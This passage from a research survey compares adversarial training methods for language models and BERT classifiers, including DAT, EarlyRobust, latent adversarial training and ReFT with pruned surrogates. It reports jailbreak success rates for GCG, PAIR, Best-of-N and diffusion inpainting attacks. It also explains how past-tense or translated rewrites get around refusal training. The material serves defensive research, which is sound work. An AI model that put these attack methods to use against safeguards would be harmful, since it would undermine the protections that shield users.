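*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that the main problem is the choice of training prompts. It divides the error into a part that comes from failing to find the worst shift around a training prompt and a part that comes from having too few kinds of prompt. CAT deals with the first part but not the second, so a model trained with it may refuse an optimised attack yet answer the same request when it is phrased in the past tense or in another language.

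Distributional adversarial training (DAT) generates new prompts with a diffusion language model. This kind of model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can start from a harmful answer and write prompts likely to lead to it, whereas an ordinary chat model writes an answer to a given prompt. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, DAT generates 1,000 prompts, tries them on the target model and keeps the 16 that produce the most harmful answers. It then runs CAT on those prompts.

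Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the loss on generated prompts and the loss on real ones:

gap ≤ 2Bt

B is the largest possible size of the loss, and t is the average mismatch between the generated and real prompts for the same answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound formalises the idea that better generated prompts make training more representative. It gives no usable number, because nobody can measure t for all natural language. It also assumes a bounded loss, but the training loss contains log-probabilities, which have no lower limit.

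The tests on 100 harmful behaviours also used generated prompts as an attack, called inpainting. Another attack, Best-of-N, tries many random alterations of a request. In the final column, a behaviour counts as broken if any attack succeeded, including repeated direct requests.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
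| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% |

The CAT models in this comparison were trained with a limit on the number of attack steps but not on the size of the embedding shift. They still failed against inpainting, so a small ε can't fully explain the gap.

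DAT's lead depends on inpainting, the same technique that produced its training prompts. On Llama 3, the other attacks together succeeded on at most 10% of behaviours against MixAT and at least 8% against DAT, so without inpainting DAT would have little or no advantage. Inpainting is still a realistic threat, since its prompts transfer well between models. But these results don't show that DAT would resist a new style of attack better than MixAT. The comparison also omits translation and past-tense rewriting, the attacks that motivated DAT.

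The quality of the generated prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate experiment on Llama 3, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour reduced inpainting's success rate to 22%, while training on the 16 least effective left it at 61%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour resulted in a success rate of 54%, lower than with the 16 least effective prompts.

Finding effective prompts takes a lot of computation before training begins. Hu and colleagues generated about 100,000 candidates to obtain 1,600 training prompts, and each candidate needed an answer from the target model and a score from a judge. Because the prompts transfer well, developers might avoid repeating most of this work by reusing one set for several models.

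## Finding a robust subnetwork early in training

Most of the methods covered so far attack the model from the first update to the last. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces EarlyRobust, which attacks BERT for only a fraction of the first epoch, prunes the parts that seem to matter least for robustness, and fine-tunes the rest on ordinary text. EarlyRobust was 7 to 14 times faster than PGD training on five datasets, and its models usually resisted word-level attacks better. Most of the speed-up comes from ending the attacks early, so it's puzzling that the models are robust.

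### Four kinds of ticket

A lottery ticket is a subnetwork that reaches about the same accuracy as the full network when it trains alone from the same starting weights. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) proposed that large networks contain such subnetworks. If the full network starts from weights θ₀, the subnetwork starts from m ⊙ θ₀, where the mask m has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The ticket is both the mask and the starting weights. In fine-tuning a pre-trained model such as BERT, θ₀ is the pre-trained weights.

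The original search method is iterative magnitude pruning. It trains the network fully, removes the small share of weights with the lowest magnitudes, resets the rest to their initial values θ₀, and repeats. Finding the subnetwork this way takes several complete training runs, so it requires more computation than training the full network once.

An early-bird ticket is a lottery ticket found near the start of training. *Drawing Early-Bird Tickets* (You, Li et al., 2019) showed that winning tickets can appear this early. To find one, a developer regularly computes a pruning mask, which marks the parts of the network that pruning would remove. The developer then counts the entries that differ from the previous mask (the Hamming distance). When the masks stop changing much, the developer prunes the network and trains only what remains.

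Subnetworks chosen for accuracy may be easy to attack. In *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) removed 20% of BERT's weights by ordinary magnitude pruning. On IMDB film reviews, the resulting subnetwork kept a clean accuracy of 94.0%. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms until the prediction changes, its accuracy was 7.2%, compared with 12.2% for the full model.

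A robust ticket is a subnetwork that, when fine-tuned on its own without attacks, has comparable accuracy to the full model and better robustness. The RobusT method does use attacks when searching for these tickets. It keeps BERT's weights fixed and learns a mask over them for 20 epochs, with a penalty on the number of weights the mask keeps.

EarlyRobust searches for robust early-bird tickets, which are subnetworks found early in adversarial training and chosen for their contribution to robustness.

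### Structured pruning and real savings

RobusT and iterative magnitude pruning are unstructured, meaning they remove individual weights scattered across the network. This hardly speeds up training on ordinary hardware, because a graphics card multiplies whole matrices, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. For example, the first matrix in a BERT MLP block is 768 by 3,072, and it stays that size even if 40% of its entries become zero.

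Structured pruning removes whole units, so the matrices shrink. If a feed-forward block's first matrix is 768 by 3,072, removing 40% of the block's neurons reduces it to 768 by 1,843, and the second matrix shrinks to match. Removing an attention head deletes its query, key and value matrices, along with the part of the output matrix that multiplies the head's output.

*EarlyBERT* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses structured pruning to find early-bird tickets in BERT. The paper compares this method with earlier work that reached 40% unstructured sparsity by iterative pruning. The earlier method took six times as long as ordinary training, while EarlyBERT took 0.76 times as long. However, the unstructured ticket lost only 0.4 points on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, while EarlyBERT lost 1.4.

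For most fine-tuning tasks, EarlyBERT uses 0.2 epochs to search for a subnetwork, removes 4 of the 12 heads in each layer and 40% of all neurons, and trains the remaining network for two epochs instead of the usual three. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs, this saved 43% of the training time. Dropping the third epoch saves 33% and the search adds about 7%, so the smaller network must account for the remaining 16 or so percentage points. Each update therefore took about three-quarters as long as before, although pruning had removed 38% of the weights in the layers.

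Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points across five tasks. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues extended the search to a full epoch, the ticket came within about 0.3 points of BERT on four tasks, but the time saved dropped to 16%. EarlyBERT chooses its tickets without attacks, so it is a useful baseline for EarlyRobust.

### How EarlyRobust works

The search starts from pre-trained BERT-base, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. Xi and colleagues give every head and every neuron a learnable importance coefficient c, which multiplies its output:

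attention(x) = Σᵢ c_H,ᵢ · headᵢ(x)

MLP(x) = ( c_F ⊙ gelu(xW_U) ) W_D

The matrix W_U widens the vector, the matrix W_D shrinks it back, and gelu is the nonlinear function between them. A coefficient of zero has the same effect as removing the unit.

The model then trains on embedding attacks, and the optimiser adjusts the weights θ and the coefficients together to minimise

max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ, c), y ) + λ_H ‖c_H‖₁ + λ_F ‖c_F‖₁

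The first term is the usual adversarial loss. The other two add up the absolute values of the coefficients for heads and neurons. They push every coefficient towards zero, so a unit keeps a large coefficient only if the unit lowers the loss under attack. The attack is FreeLB, which takes five steps per update and also trains on the intermediate steps.

Every 0.05 epochs, EarlyRobust ranks the units by coefficient and creates a mask marking the ones it would prune. It then measures the normalised Hamming distance between this mask and the previous one. The search ends when this distance has been below 0.1 five times in a row, for both heads and neurons. Xi and colleagues report that the pattern typically emerges within 0.15 to 0.3 epochs, and that a stricter threshold than 0.1 didn't make the models more robust.

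A distance threshold of 0.1 still allows a fair amount of change. EarlyRobust prunes one-sixth of the heads, or 24 of 144, and replacing one pruned head with another changes two of the mask's 144 entries. Seven of the 24 pruned heads could therefore change between checks, and the distance would be 14/144, just under the threshold. Two random masks that each prune 24 heads would differ in about 28% of their entries.

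EarlyRobust then removes the units with the smallest coefficients. It ranks heads from all layers in one list and neurons in another, and keeps at least one head in each layer because the network would be untrainable otherwise. It removes 40% of the neurons on IMDB, 30% on SST-2 (short film-review sentences) and 20% on AG News (news articles sorted by topic). On IMDB, pruning reduces the number of weights in BERT's layers from 85 million to 58 million.

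Finally, the remaining weights return to their pre-trained values, and the ticket trains for ten epochs on unaltered text with the ordinary loss. The reset discards everything the weights learned from the attacks, so only the mask carries over. The mask records whether to keep or remove each of the 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

### Results against word-level attacks

Xi and colleagues tested their models with three attacks. Besides TextFooler, they used TextBugger, which misspells words and swaps them, and BERT-Attack, which uses a second BERT to suggest replacements. InfoBERT, one of the baselines, is an adversarial training method that also limits how much information the model keeps about its input. These are the results on IMDB:

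| Method | Speed relative to PGD | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.4× | 92.1% | 11.8% | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| EarlyBERT | 15.6× | 91.9% | 3.4% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 1.0× | 93.2% | 30.2% | 41.6% | 21.8% |
| FreeLB | 1.2× | 93.2% | 35.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| InfoBERT | 0.3× | 93.3% | 49.6% | 53.8% | 47.2% |
| RobusT | 0.4× | 91.8% | 58.6% | 63.6% | 58.0% |
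| EarlyRobust | 12.6× | 91.8% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 63.0% |

EarlyRobust was more than twice as accurate as PGD under TextFooler but lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy. It beat InfoBERT by a smaller margin, 14 points, but InfoBERT took about 40 times as long to train.

The other datasets gave closer results:

| Dataset and method | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 17.9% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
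| SST-2, PGD | 18.1% | 44.2% | 13.4% |
| SST-2, FreeLB | 29.4% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| SST-2, EarlyRobust | 28.8% | 46.3% | 22.7% |
| AG News, ordinary fine-tuning | 28.6% | 45.2% | 17.6% |
| AG News, PGD | 36.8% | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| AG News, FreeLB | 34.8% | 54.2% | 20.4% |
| AG News, EarlyRobust | 41.0% | 50.0% | 32.2% |

On SST-2, FreeLB was slightly better under all three attacks. On AG News, EarlyRobust led under TextFooler and BERT-Attack but did worse than both PGD and FreeLB under TextBugger. The sampling error is up to about four points on IMDB and AG News, where the attacks ran on 500 texts, and about three points on SST-2, where they ran on 872. FreeLB's lead on SST-2 is therefore mostly within the sampling error, while the 34-point lead over PGD under TextFooler on IMDB is far larger than the error.

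EarlyRobust also led on two tasks that compare pairs of sentences. Under TextFooler, it scored 18.8% on QNLI, compared with 12.8% for FreeLB, and 32.6% on QQP, compared with 27.4% for FreeLB.

### Where the speed-up comes from

EarlyRobust's 12.6-fold speed-up on IMDB is mostly the difference between adversarial training and ordinary training. Fine-tuning the full BERT without any attacks is already 9.4 times faster than PGD. Taking the inverse of each speed-up gives the training time as a share of PGD's:

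| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.6% | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| EarlyBERT | 6.4% | 5.4% | 13.9% |
| EarlyRobust | 7.9% | 7.3% | 14.3% |

On IMDB, EarlyRobust saves 92.1% of PGD's training time. Ordinary fine-tuning alone saves 89.4%, so it takes 10.6% of PGD's time. Pruning reduces that to 6.4% (the EarlyBERT row), and searching with attacks adds 1.5 points, for a total of 7.9%. Overall, EarlyRobust trains 12.6 times as fast as PGD. Dropping the attacks speeds up training by a factor of 9.4, pruning by a further 1.66, and the slower search multiplies the speed by 0.81.

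If the attacks had to continue after pruning, little of the speed-up would be left. PGD training would be about 1.5 times faster on the pruned network than on the full one, judging by the number of weights, or 1.66 times faster, judging by EarlyBERT's timing. The timings seem rough, because the benefit of pruning varies more than the number of weights can explain. On SST-2, EarlyBERT removed a quarter of the weights and was 1.8 times faster than fine-tuning, but on AG News it removed a fifth and was only 1.06 times faster.

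The PGD baseline may also have been slow. PGD with k steps should take k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. If the baseline used five steps, as EarlyRobust's search did, it should have taken 6 times as long as fine-tuning instead of 9.4. EarlyRobust would then be about 8 times faster than PGD. The comparison also leaves out single-step training. A method with two passes per update would take about 2.7 times as long as EarlyRobust on IMDB, a much smaller gap than the reported speedup.

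These times don't include choosing the settings. The share of neurons to prune and the penalties λ_H and λ_F differ between datasets, and the penalties vary by a factor of up to 30. Robustness first rises as EarlyRobust prunes more and then falls sharply, so a poor choice could make the model much less robust. Testing one setting against one attack can also take more compute than training the model. TextFooler queried the IMDB model about 2,000 times per review, or about a million forward passes for 500 reviews. Fine-tuning on IMDB's 25,000 training reviews for ten epochs takes about as much compute as 750,000 forward passes, if a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

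### How an ordinarily fine-tuned model could be robust

Zheng, Bao and colleagues suggest that some pre-trained weights contribute little to accuracy but make a model easier to attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary text doesn't train the model to stop using them. If a short adversarial search can identify these weights, pruning them removes the weakness, and later training can't bring it back.

Xi and colleagues' ablations mostly fit this explanation. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler:

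| Version | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EarlyRobust | 63.8% | 28.8% | 41.0% |
| Search without attacks | 6.4% | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Search without the sparsity penalty | 31.2% | 8.5% | 31.2% |
| Random subnetwork | 6.2% | 9.1% | 19.4% |
| Ticket started from random weights | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Full-sized BERT with random weights in place of the pruned ones | 4.0% | 20.0% | 36.6% |

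Having fewer parameters doesn't make the model robust by itself, since random subnetworks were less robust than the full BERT on all three datasets. The units have to be chosen by a search that uses attacks. The choice of units has little effect on clean accuracy. On IMDB, the random subnetworks averaged 91.1% on unaltered reviews, 0.7 points below EarlyRobust.

The last two rows show that the ticket's mask and its pre-trained weights both matter. The mask is useless without the pre-trained weights. Restoring the network to full size by filling the pruned positions with random weights removed nearly all the robustness on IMDB. On AG News, however, the refilled network scored 36.6%, well above the 28.6% from ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the benefit on AG News seems to come from removing particular pre-trained weights, whether or not random weights replace them.

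Robustness also depends heavily on which neurons are pruned. When Xi and colleagues pruned the same share of neurons in every layer instead of ranking neurons across all layers, IMDB accuracy under TextFooler fell from 63.8% to 35.4%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.1 points. They take this to mean that some layers contribute more to robustness than others.

*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) independently supports the idea that a mask can make a network robust. It searched for subnetworks inside randomly initialised networks, using attacks to update the mask while leaving the weights unchanged, and found some that were robust. But that search chooses among individual weights, and the network isn't changed afterwards. EarlyRobust makes far fewer choices, using a fraction of an epoch of data, and then retrains every remaining weight without attacks.

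### Whether the attacks measure robustness

Another possible explanation is that EarlyRobust makes adversarial examples harder to find, so the attacks miss some that exist. All three attacks choose their changes by measuring how the model's output responds. If single changes barely affect the output, the attacks have little basis for choosing between them.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how large this effect can be. A classifier computes a score l for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

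P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. A lower T makes the model more confident without changing which class has the highest score. Suppose the right class leads by 3, and swapping a word reduces the lead to 2. At T = 1, its probability falls from 95% to 88%, so the attack can use the drop to identify the swap as helpful. At T = 0.1, both probabilities round to 1 in single-precision arithmetic, which hides the drop.

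Raina and colleagues tried this on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with a dataset of film reviews. Lowering the temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the model's prediction for any given text stayed the same. They then reset the temperature to a sensible value, attacked that version and ran the resulting texts on the overconfident model. Its accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

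Training can produce the same illusion of robustness by accident. A version of PGD training that normalises gradients made the model almost 100% confident. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0%, but fell to 17.7% after this correction. Ordinary PGD training and FreeLB didn't make models this overconfident, and they gained only about two points over the baseline, which suggests that real improvements under this attack tend to be small.

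It is not known whether this affects EarlyRobust, because Raina and colleagues didn't test tickets and Xi and colleagues didn't correct for confidence. One reason to suspect it does is that EarlyRobust's three scores on IMDB are nearly identical (63.8%, 63.8% and 63.0%), while the same attacks gave scores 20 points apart for the PGD-trained model. Attacks of different strength would give similar scores if they got no useful signal from about two-thirds of the reviews, but also if the model were truly robust on those reviews.

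Training time may also affect accuracy under attack. Under TextFooler, ordinarily fine-tuned BERT scored 5.0% on SST-2 when Zheng, Bao and colleagues trained it with BERT's default settings, and 17.9% when Xi and colleagues trained it for ten epochs. In one of Zheng, Bao and colleagues' control experiments on SST-2, extending fine-tuning from three epochs to ten raised accuracy under attack from 15.7% to 27.5%, slightly above the robust ticket's 26.7%. The extra training involved no attacks, and longer training often makes a model more confident.

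This can't be the whole explanation, because Xi and colleagues also trained their random tickets and EarlyBERT for ten epochs, and both were weak on IMDB. The full BERT scored about 12% on IMDB in both papers. If overconfidence explains EarlyRobust's result on IMDB, the mask must somehow cause that overconfidence.

An attack that fails tries all its candidates before stopping, so the number of queries rises whether the model is robust or the search is poorly guided. TextFooler needed 2,013 queries per review against EarlyRobust and 922 against an ordinarily fine-tuned model. Xi and colleagues count this as a sign of robustness, but the difference alone doesn't establish it.

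*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) points out another weakness of word-substitution tests, that altered text doesn't always keep its original meaning. The original label may then be wrong, so some of the model's "errors" could be correct answers. This problem affects every method in the comparison.

A check that needs fairly little compute would be to rescale EarlyRobust's temperature on a validation set, repeat TextFooler on the rescaled model, and test the original model on the resulting texts. Until someone does this, the safest reading of the ablations is that the choice of units strongly affects how often these attacks succeed, but they don't show how much of the 63.8% would remain under a better attack. RobusT's similar results add some support, but the two papers share several authors and use the same attacks.

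### Pruning first and attacking later

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) nearly reverses EarlyRobust's approach for image classifiers. Its method, Robust Bird, finds an early-bird ticket through ordinary training. It removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, checks that successive masks differ by less than 0.1, and resets the remaining weights to their initial values. It then trains the ticket with PGD-10 for the usual 200 epochs.

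They also tested Flying Bird, a method with no separate search for a subnetwork. It starts from a random sparse network and regularly replaces the smallest weights with connections that have large gradients during adversarial training. Flying Bird+ also adjusts the number of weights, removing more when the network overfits and adding more when it stops improving.

These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 80% of the weights removed. Accuracies are from the best checkpoint, and the last column gives the number of arithmetic operations over the whole training process.

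| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 81.2% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Random pruning | 77.8% | 49.3% | 20% |
| Smaller ordinary network | 76.6% | 49.0% | 9% |
| Robust Bird | 78.5% | 50.2% | 27% |
| Flying Bird+ | 80.7% | 51.7% | 16% |

Robust Bird came within a point of the full network's robustness while using about a quarter of the operations. Under the stricter AutoAttack, it scored 45.9%, compared with 47.4% for the full network and 47.1% for Flying Bird+. Robust overfitting was also milder in the sparse networks. By the end of training, accuracy under PGD-20 had dropped 7.5 points from its best for the full network and 4.1 points for Robust Bird.

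The saving in operations wouldn't bring a similar saving in time on ordinary hardware, because the pruning is unstructured. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report operations rather than training times and leave pruning whole channels for future work. On a normal graphics card, the smaller ordinary network is probably more practical, although it was 1.1 points less robust than Robust Bird. It has the same number of weights as the sparse networks, and its savings need no special software.

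The choice of subnetwork mattered much less in Robust Bird than in EarlyRobust. Robust Bird's ticket was only 0.9 points more robust than a randomly pruned network, whereas EarlyRobust's was 58 points better than a random one on IMDB. Using attacks to search for tickets didn't help either. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, tickets with 90% of the weights removed scored 25.8% when found with ordinary training, 25.3% with PGD-10, and 25.2% with Fast AT.

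These results are compatible with EarlyRobust's because Robust Bird learns its robustness after pruning. Its ticket only has to train well, while EarlyRobust's has to supply all the robustness. But the results also give a reason for caution, because pruning changed robustness by a point or two when Chen, Zhang and colleagues used stronger attacks and trained against them throughout. An obvious next experiment would be to keep attacking an EarlyRobust ticket during fine-tuning, but Xi and colleagues don't report one.

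### Early-bird tickets in newer models

Researchers have since looked for early-bird tickets in many other kinds of model. *Early Transformers* (2024) studies them in vision transformers and language models. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) uses them to train image-generating diffusion models more efficiently, and lists earlier successes with convolutional networks, other image generators and networks that process graphs. This research is mainly about saving computation while keeping ordinary performance, so it gives little indication of whether the tickets are robust.

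Pruning methods for larger language models have a similar aim. *APT* (2024) prunes RoBERTa and the larger LLaMA models while fine-tuning them, and reports savings in training memory. *Adapt-Pruner* (2025) removes whole structures from Llama 3.1 8B and compares pruning methods by their average accuracy on seven common-sense question sets. Such scores can't replace a robustness test. EarlyRobust's random tickets nearly matched its clean accuracy on IMDB but almost always failed under attack.

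Larger models also make the search harder to justify. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency, scalability and the lack of an agreed experimental setting among the open problems. EarlyRobust's masks varied greatly between datasets. On SST-2, for example, EarlyRobust removed heads mainly from the lower layers and neurons mainly from the upper ones. A chat model would need a mask that works for every kind of request, rather than for a single task as in a classifier.

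Applying EarlyRobust to a chat model would also mean fine-tuning without attacks, which has done little to make chat models robust. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed only the embedding attacks from CAPO, training barely changed how often GCG succeeded. The choice of heads and neurons in the robust early-bird ticket would have to provide all the robustness that CAPO gets from those attacks.

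## Computing attacks on a pruned copy and training few parameters

EarlyRobust prunes BERT and trains only what remains, whereas He and colleagues compute the attacks on a pruned copy of the model, the surrogate. They then train the full model on those attacks, freezing almost all of its weights and training only a small edit to its activations. Both the use of a surrogate and the activation edit build on latent adversarial training.

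### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's internal activations, then trains the model to give the right output anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into lower layers f and upper layers g. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

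If f only looks up embeddings, this is an embedding-space attack like the one in CAT. If f includes several layers, the attack changes vectors that already combine information from different words. Casper and colleagues expect these vectors to represent more abstract concepts, so a small shift might trigger a failure that is hard to trigger through the input. As with embedding attacks, users can't make these shifts, but training against them is meant to protect against failures that the developer didn't think to look for.

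Casper and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on 18 kinds of attack that were absent from training, and scored each method by the area under its curve of clean against robust accuracy. Latent adversarial training (LAT) produced a 68% larger improvement in this score than adversarial training on pixels. For a text classifier, LAT's improvement was only 1.1% larger than that of adversarial training on embeddings. When they planted a hidden trigger in a language model, some configurations of both kinds of training made the model more susceptible to it.

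*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made the attack targeted, pushing a chat model towards a particular harmful answer. The attack perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the prompt's token positions. Combined with embedding attacks, this method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure for Llama 2 7B, using over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The ratios probably differ so much because a GPU can test many of R2D2's candidate suffixes in parallel.

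The saving comes from replacing the token search, since embedding attacks alone took the same compute in the reported count. Attacking deeper layers is mainly meant to improve robustness, though it can also save a little compute.

### Editing activations instead of retraining the model

He and colleagues apply LAT to language models that classify text, mainly labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A small classification layer predicts the label from the last token's final hidden state, and an attacker appends tokens to the review to change that label. During training, eight PGD steps perturb the activations at one layer.

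Standard LAT then updates every weight. He and colleagues instead freeze the model and use representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which learns a correction to the hidden state h at one layer:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ( Wh + b − Rh )

The r rows of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1, so Rh gives the components of h along them. Wh + b gives new values for these components, and the formula replaces the old values with the new ones. Suppose r = 1 and h has a component of 5 along the single row. If Wh + b equals 2, the edit changes that component from 5 to 2 and does not change the rest of h.

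With rank r = 64, the edit has about 524,000 trainable parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.0066% of the model. But it can't remove any part of a perturbation that lies outside its 64 directions, while the attack can use all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. The success rate of GCG, the suffix search, therefore fell as r increased, from 94% at r = 4 to 87% at 16, 56% at 32 and 15% at 64. Clean accuracy was 97% or 98% at every rank, so a rank that is sufficient for ordinary accuracy may be far too low for robustness.

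### Why editing only the last token fails

The classifier reads only the last token, so it might seem enough to correct the hidden state there. Attention prevents this from working. In the next layer, the output at the last position is a weighted average of values from all positions, including the other attacked ones. If those positions still have shifts Δₜ, attention adds

Σ αₜ W_V Δₜ

to the last position, where αₜ is the attention weight on position t and W_V is the matrix that computes the values. Suppose the edit restores the last token perfectly, but nine earlier suffix tokens keep their perturbations. If each gets 5% of the attention and all nine shifts are identical, the last position receives 45% of one token's shift, multiplied by W_V.

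He and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage:

‖ô − o‖ ≥ ‖ Σ αₜ W_V Δₜ ‖ − E_attn − E_T

Here o is the clean attention output, ô is the output after attack and edit, and E_T accounts for any error left at the last token. E_attn accounts for changes in the attention weights, which could in principle cancel some of the leak. The bound is informative only when the first term is larger than the other two combined.

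The remedy is to apply the same edit to a window of tokens at the end of the text. A second theorem shows that if the edit brings every vector in the window close to its clean value, the output at the last position also stays close to its clean value. The theorem assumes that training has produced such an edit, so an experiment on Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, is better evidence. Lengthening the window from 1 token to 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

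Edits near the end of the network worked much worse than edits in early or middle layers, probably because the perturbation had already spread through many layers by then.

The window also gave some protection when the attacker inserted tokens elsewhere. It reduced the success rate from 58% to 34% for tokens placed 90% of the way through the review. Tokens at the beginning had little effect on this classifier even without a defence.

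### Choosing which neurons the surrogate needs

Freezing the weights reduces the computation needed for the training update but not for the attack, which accounts for most of LAT's computation. The pruned surrogate makes each attack step require less computation. He and colleagues prune only neurons in the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Because this pruning is structured, it can speed up the attack on ordinary hardware.

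They score neuron j by adding up, over a small set of clean training texts and all token positions,

| aⱼ · ∂L/∂aⱼ |

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation. To a first approximation, setting aⱼ to zero changes the loss by this amount. A neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.001 scores only 0.01. One with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, so it is more important despite being less active. The method ranks neurons from all layers together and removes the lowest-scoring 25%.

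Each update then has four steps:

1. Put the current ReFT edit into the surrogate.
2. Run PGD on the surrogate to find a perturbation of the activations.
3. Add that perturbation to the same layer of the full model.
4. Train the edit on the full model's clean and adversarial losses.

The method relies on transferability, as ATTA does when it reuses a perturbation from the previous epoch. The frozen weights should help attacks transfer, because the surrogate always contains the latest edit and the rest of the full model never changes, so the two can't diverge during training.

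The choice of neurons matters more than one might expect from removing only a quarter of them. These are GCG's success rates against Pythia-1.4B on IMDB:

| Surrogate used in training | GCG success rate |
|---|---|
| Unpruned | 26% |
| 25% pruned by activation times gradient | 33% |
| 50% pruned by activation times gradient | 89% |
| 75% pruned by activation times gradient | 95% |
| 25% pruned at random | 95% |
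| 25% pruned by difference in activation between classes | 97% |

The rate was 97% without any defence, so training with a badly chosen surrogate was almost useless. The perturbations probably worked on the surrogate but hardly affected the full model, so it gained little from training on them. The difference-in-activation score doesn't measure how a neuron affects the loss, and it did no better than random selection. Scoring neurons by activation times gradient mostly kept those in early and middle layers.

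He et al. tested only 100 texts, so the difference between 26% and 33% is within sampling error. On a spam-detection task, 25% pruning lowered the success rate from 26% to 8%. They suggest that pruning removed noisy neurons and gave the attack a cleaner direction. But at 50% pruning the rate was 76%, so the safe range seems narrow on both tasks.

A third theorem bounds how much weaker a surrogate's PGD steps are than the full model's. The bound grows with the sum of activation times gradient over the pruned neurons, which supports the choice of score. But the proof covers neurons in only one layer and assumes that the remaining neurons have the same gradients in the surrogate as in the full model, so it can't predict the sharp failure between 25% and 50%.

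### What the combined method saves

The main comparison on IMDB includes full LAT and a version of CAT for classifiers. The RandomToken attack tries 500 random suffixes. The last column gives the number of operations, in trillions, for one training step on a 512-token text.

| Model | Method | Clean accuracy | RandomToken | GCG | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAT | 95% | 0% | 2% | 167.0 |
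| | CAT | 98% | 1% | 8% | 184.5 |
| | ReFT and surrogate | 98% | 5% | 15% | 139.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAT | 95% | 6% | 10% | 66.4 |
| | CAT | 97% | 3% | 35% | 75.9 |
| | ReFT and surrogate | 98% | 38% | 26% | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 96% | 1% | 14% | 28.6 |
| | CAT | 98% | 4% | 19% | 32.2 |
| | ReFT and surrogate | 94% | 14% | 33% | 19.6 |

The method reduces computation by 29.6% on average compared with LAT, ranging from 16% on Llama to 41% on Qwen. However, GCG attacks succeed more often against all three models when they are trained with this method than with LAT. On Llama, the success rate is 15%, compared with 2% for LAT.

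The reported 16% saving in computation on Llama seems to leave out the pruning. He and colleagues give a formula for the computation, expressed here in units of one forward pass. On Llama, LAT's attack takes 14.75 units and its training update takes 7. The update with ReFT takes 3.4, because the frozen weights need no gradients and the backward pass stops at the edited layer. With an unpruned surrogate, the total falls from 21.75 to 18.2, which matches the reported saving. Pruning 25% of the MLP neurons should reduce the total further to about 15.7, a saving of 28%.

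Other parts of the comparison favour the method. The formula includes an extra forward pass for LAT that only reads the shape of the activations. On Qwen, the method attacks layer 18 and LAT attacks layer 8, so the method's backward passes are shorter. If both attacked layer 8, the saving would be roughly 30% instead of 41%. He and colleagues also estimate that 25% pruning saves about 20% of the computation on Pythia, but their formula gives about 14%.

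Running full LAT with fewer attack steps would be a simpler way to save the same amount of computation. By the same formula, LAT would match the method's computation with six steps on Llama, four on Pythia and three on Qwen. He and colleagues don't test this. In earlier experiments on images, the last few PGD steps added little robustness, so shortened LAT could well produce more robust models than the surrogate method for the same computation.

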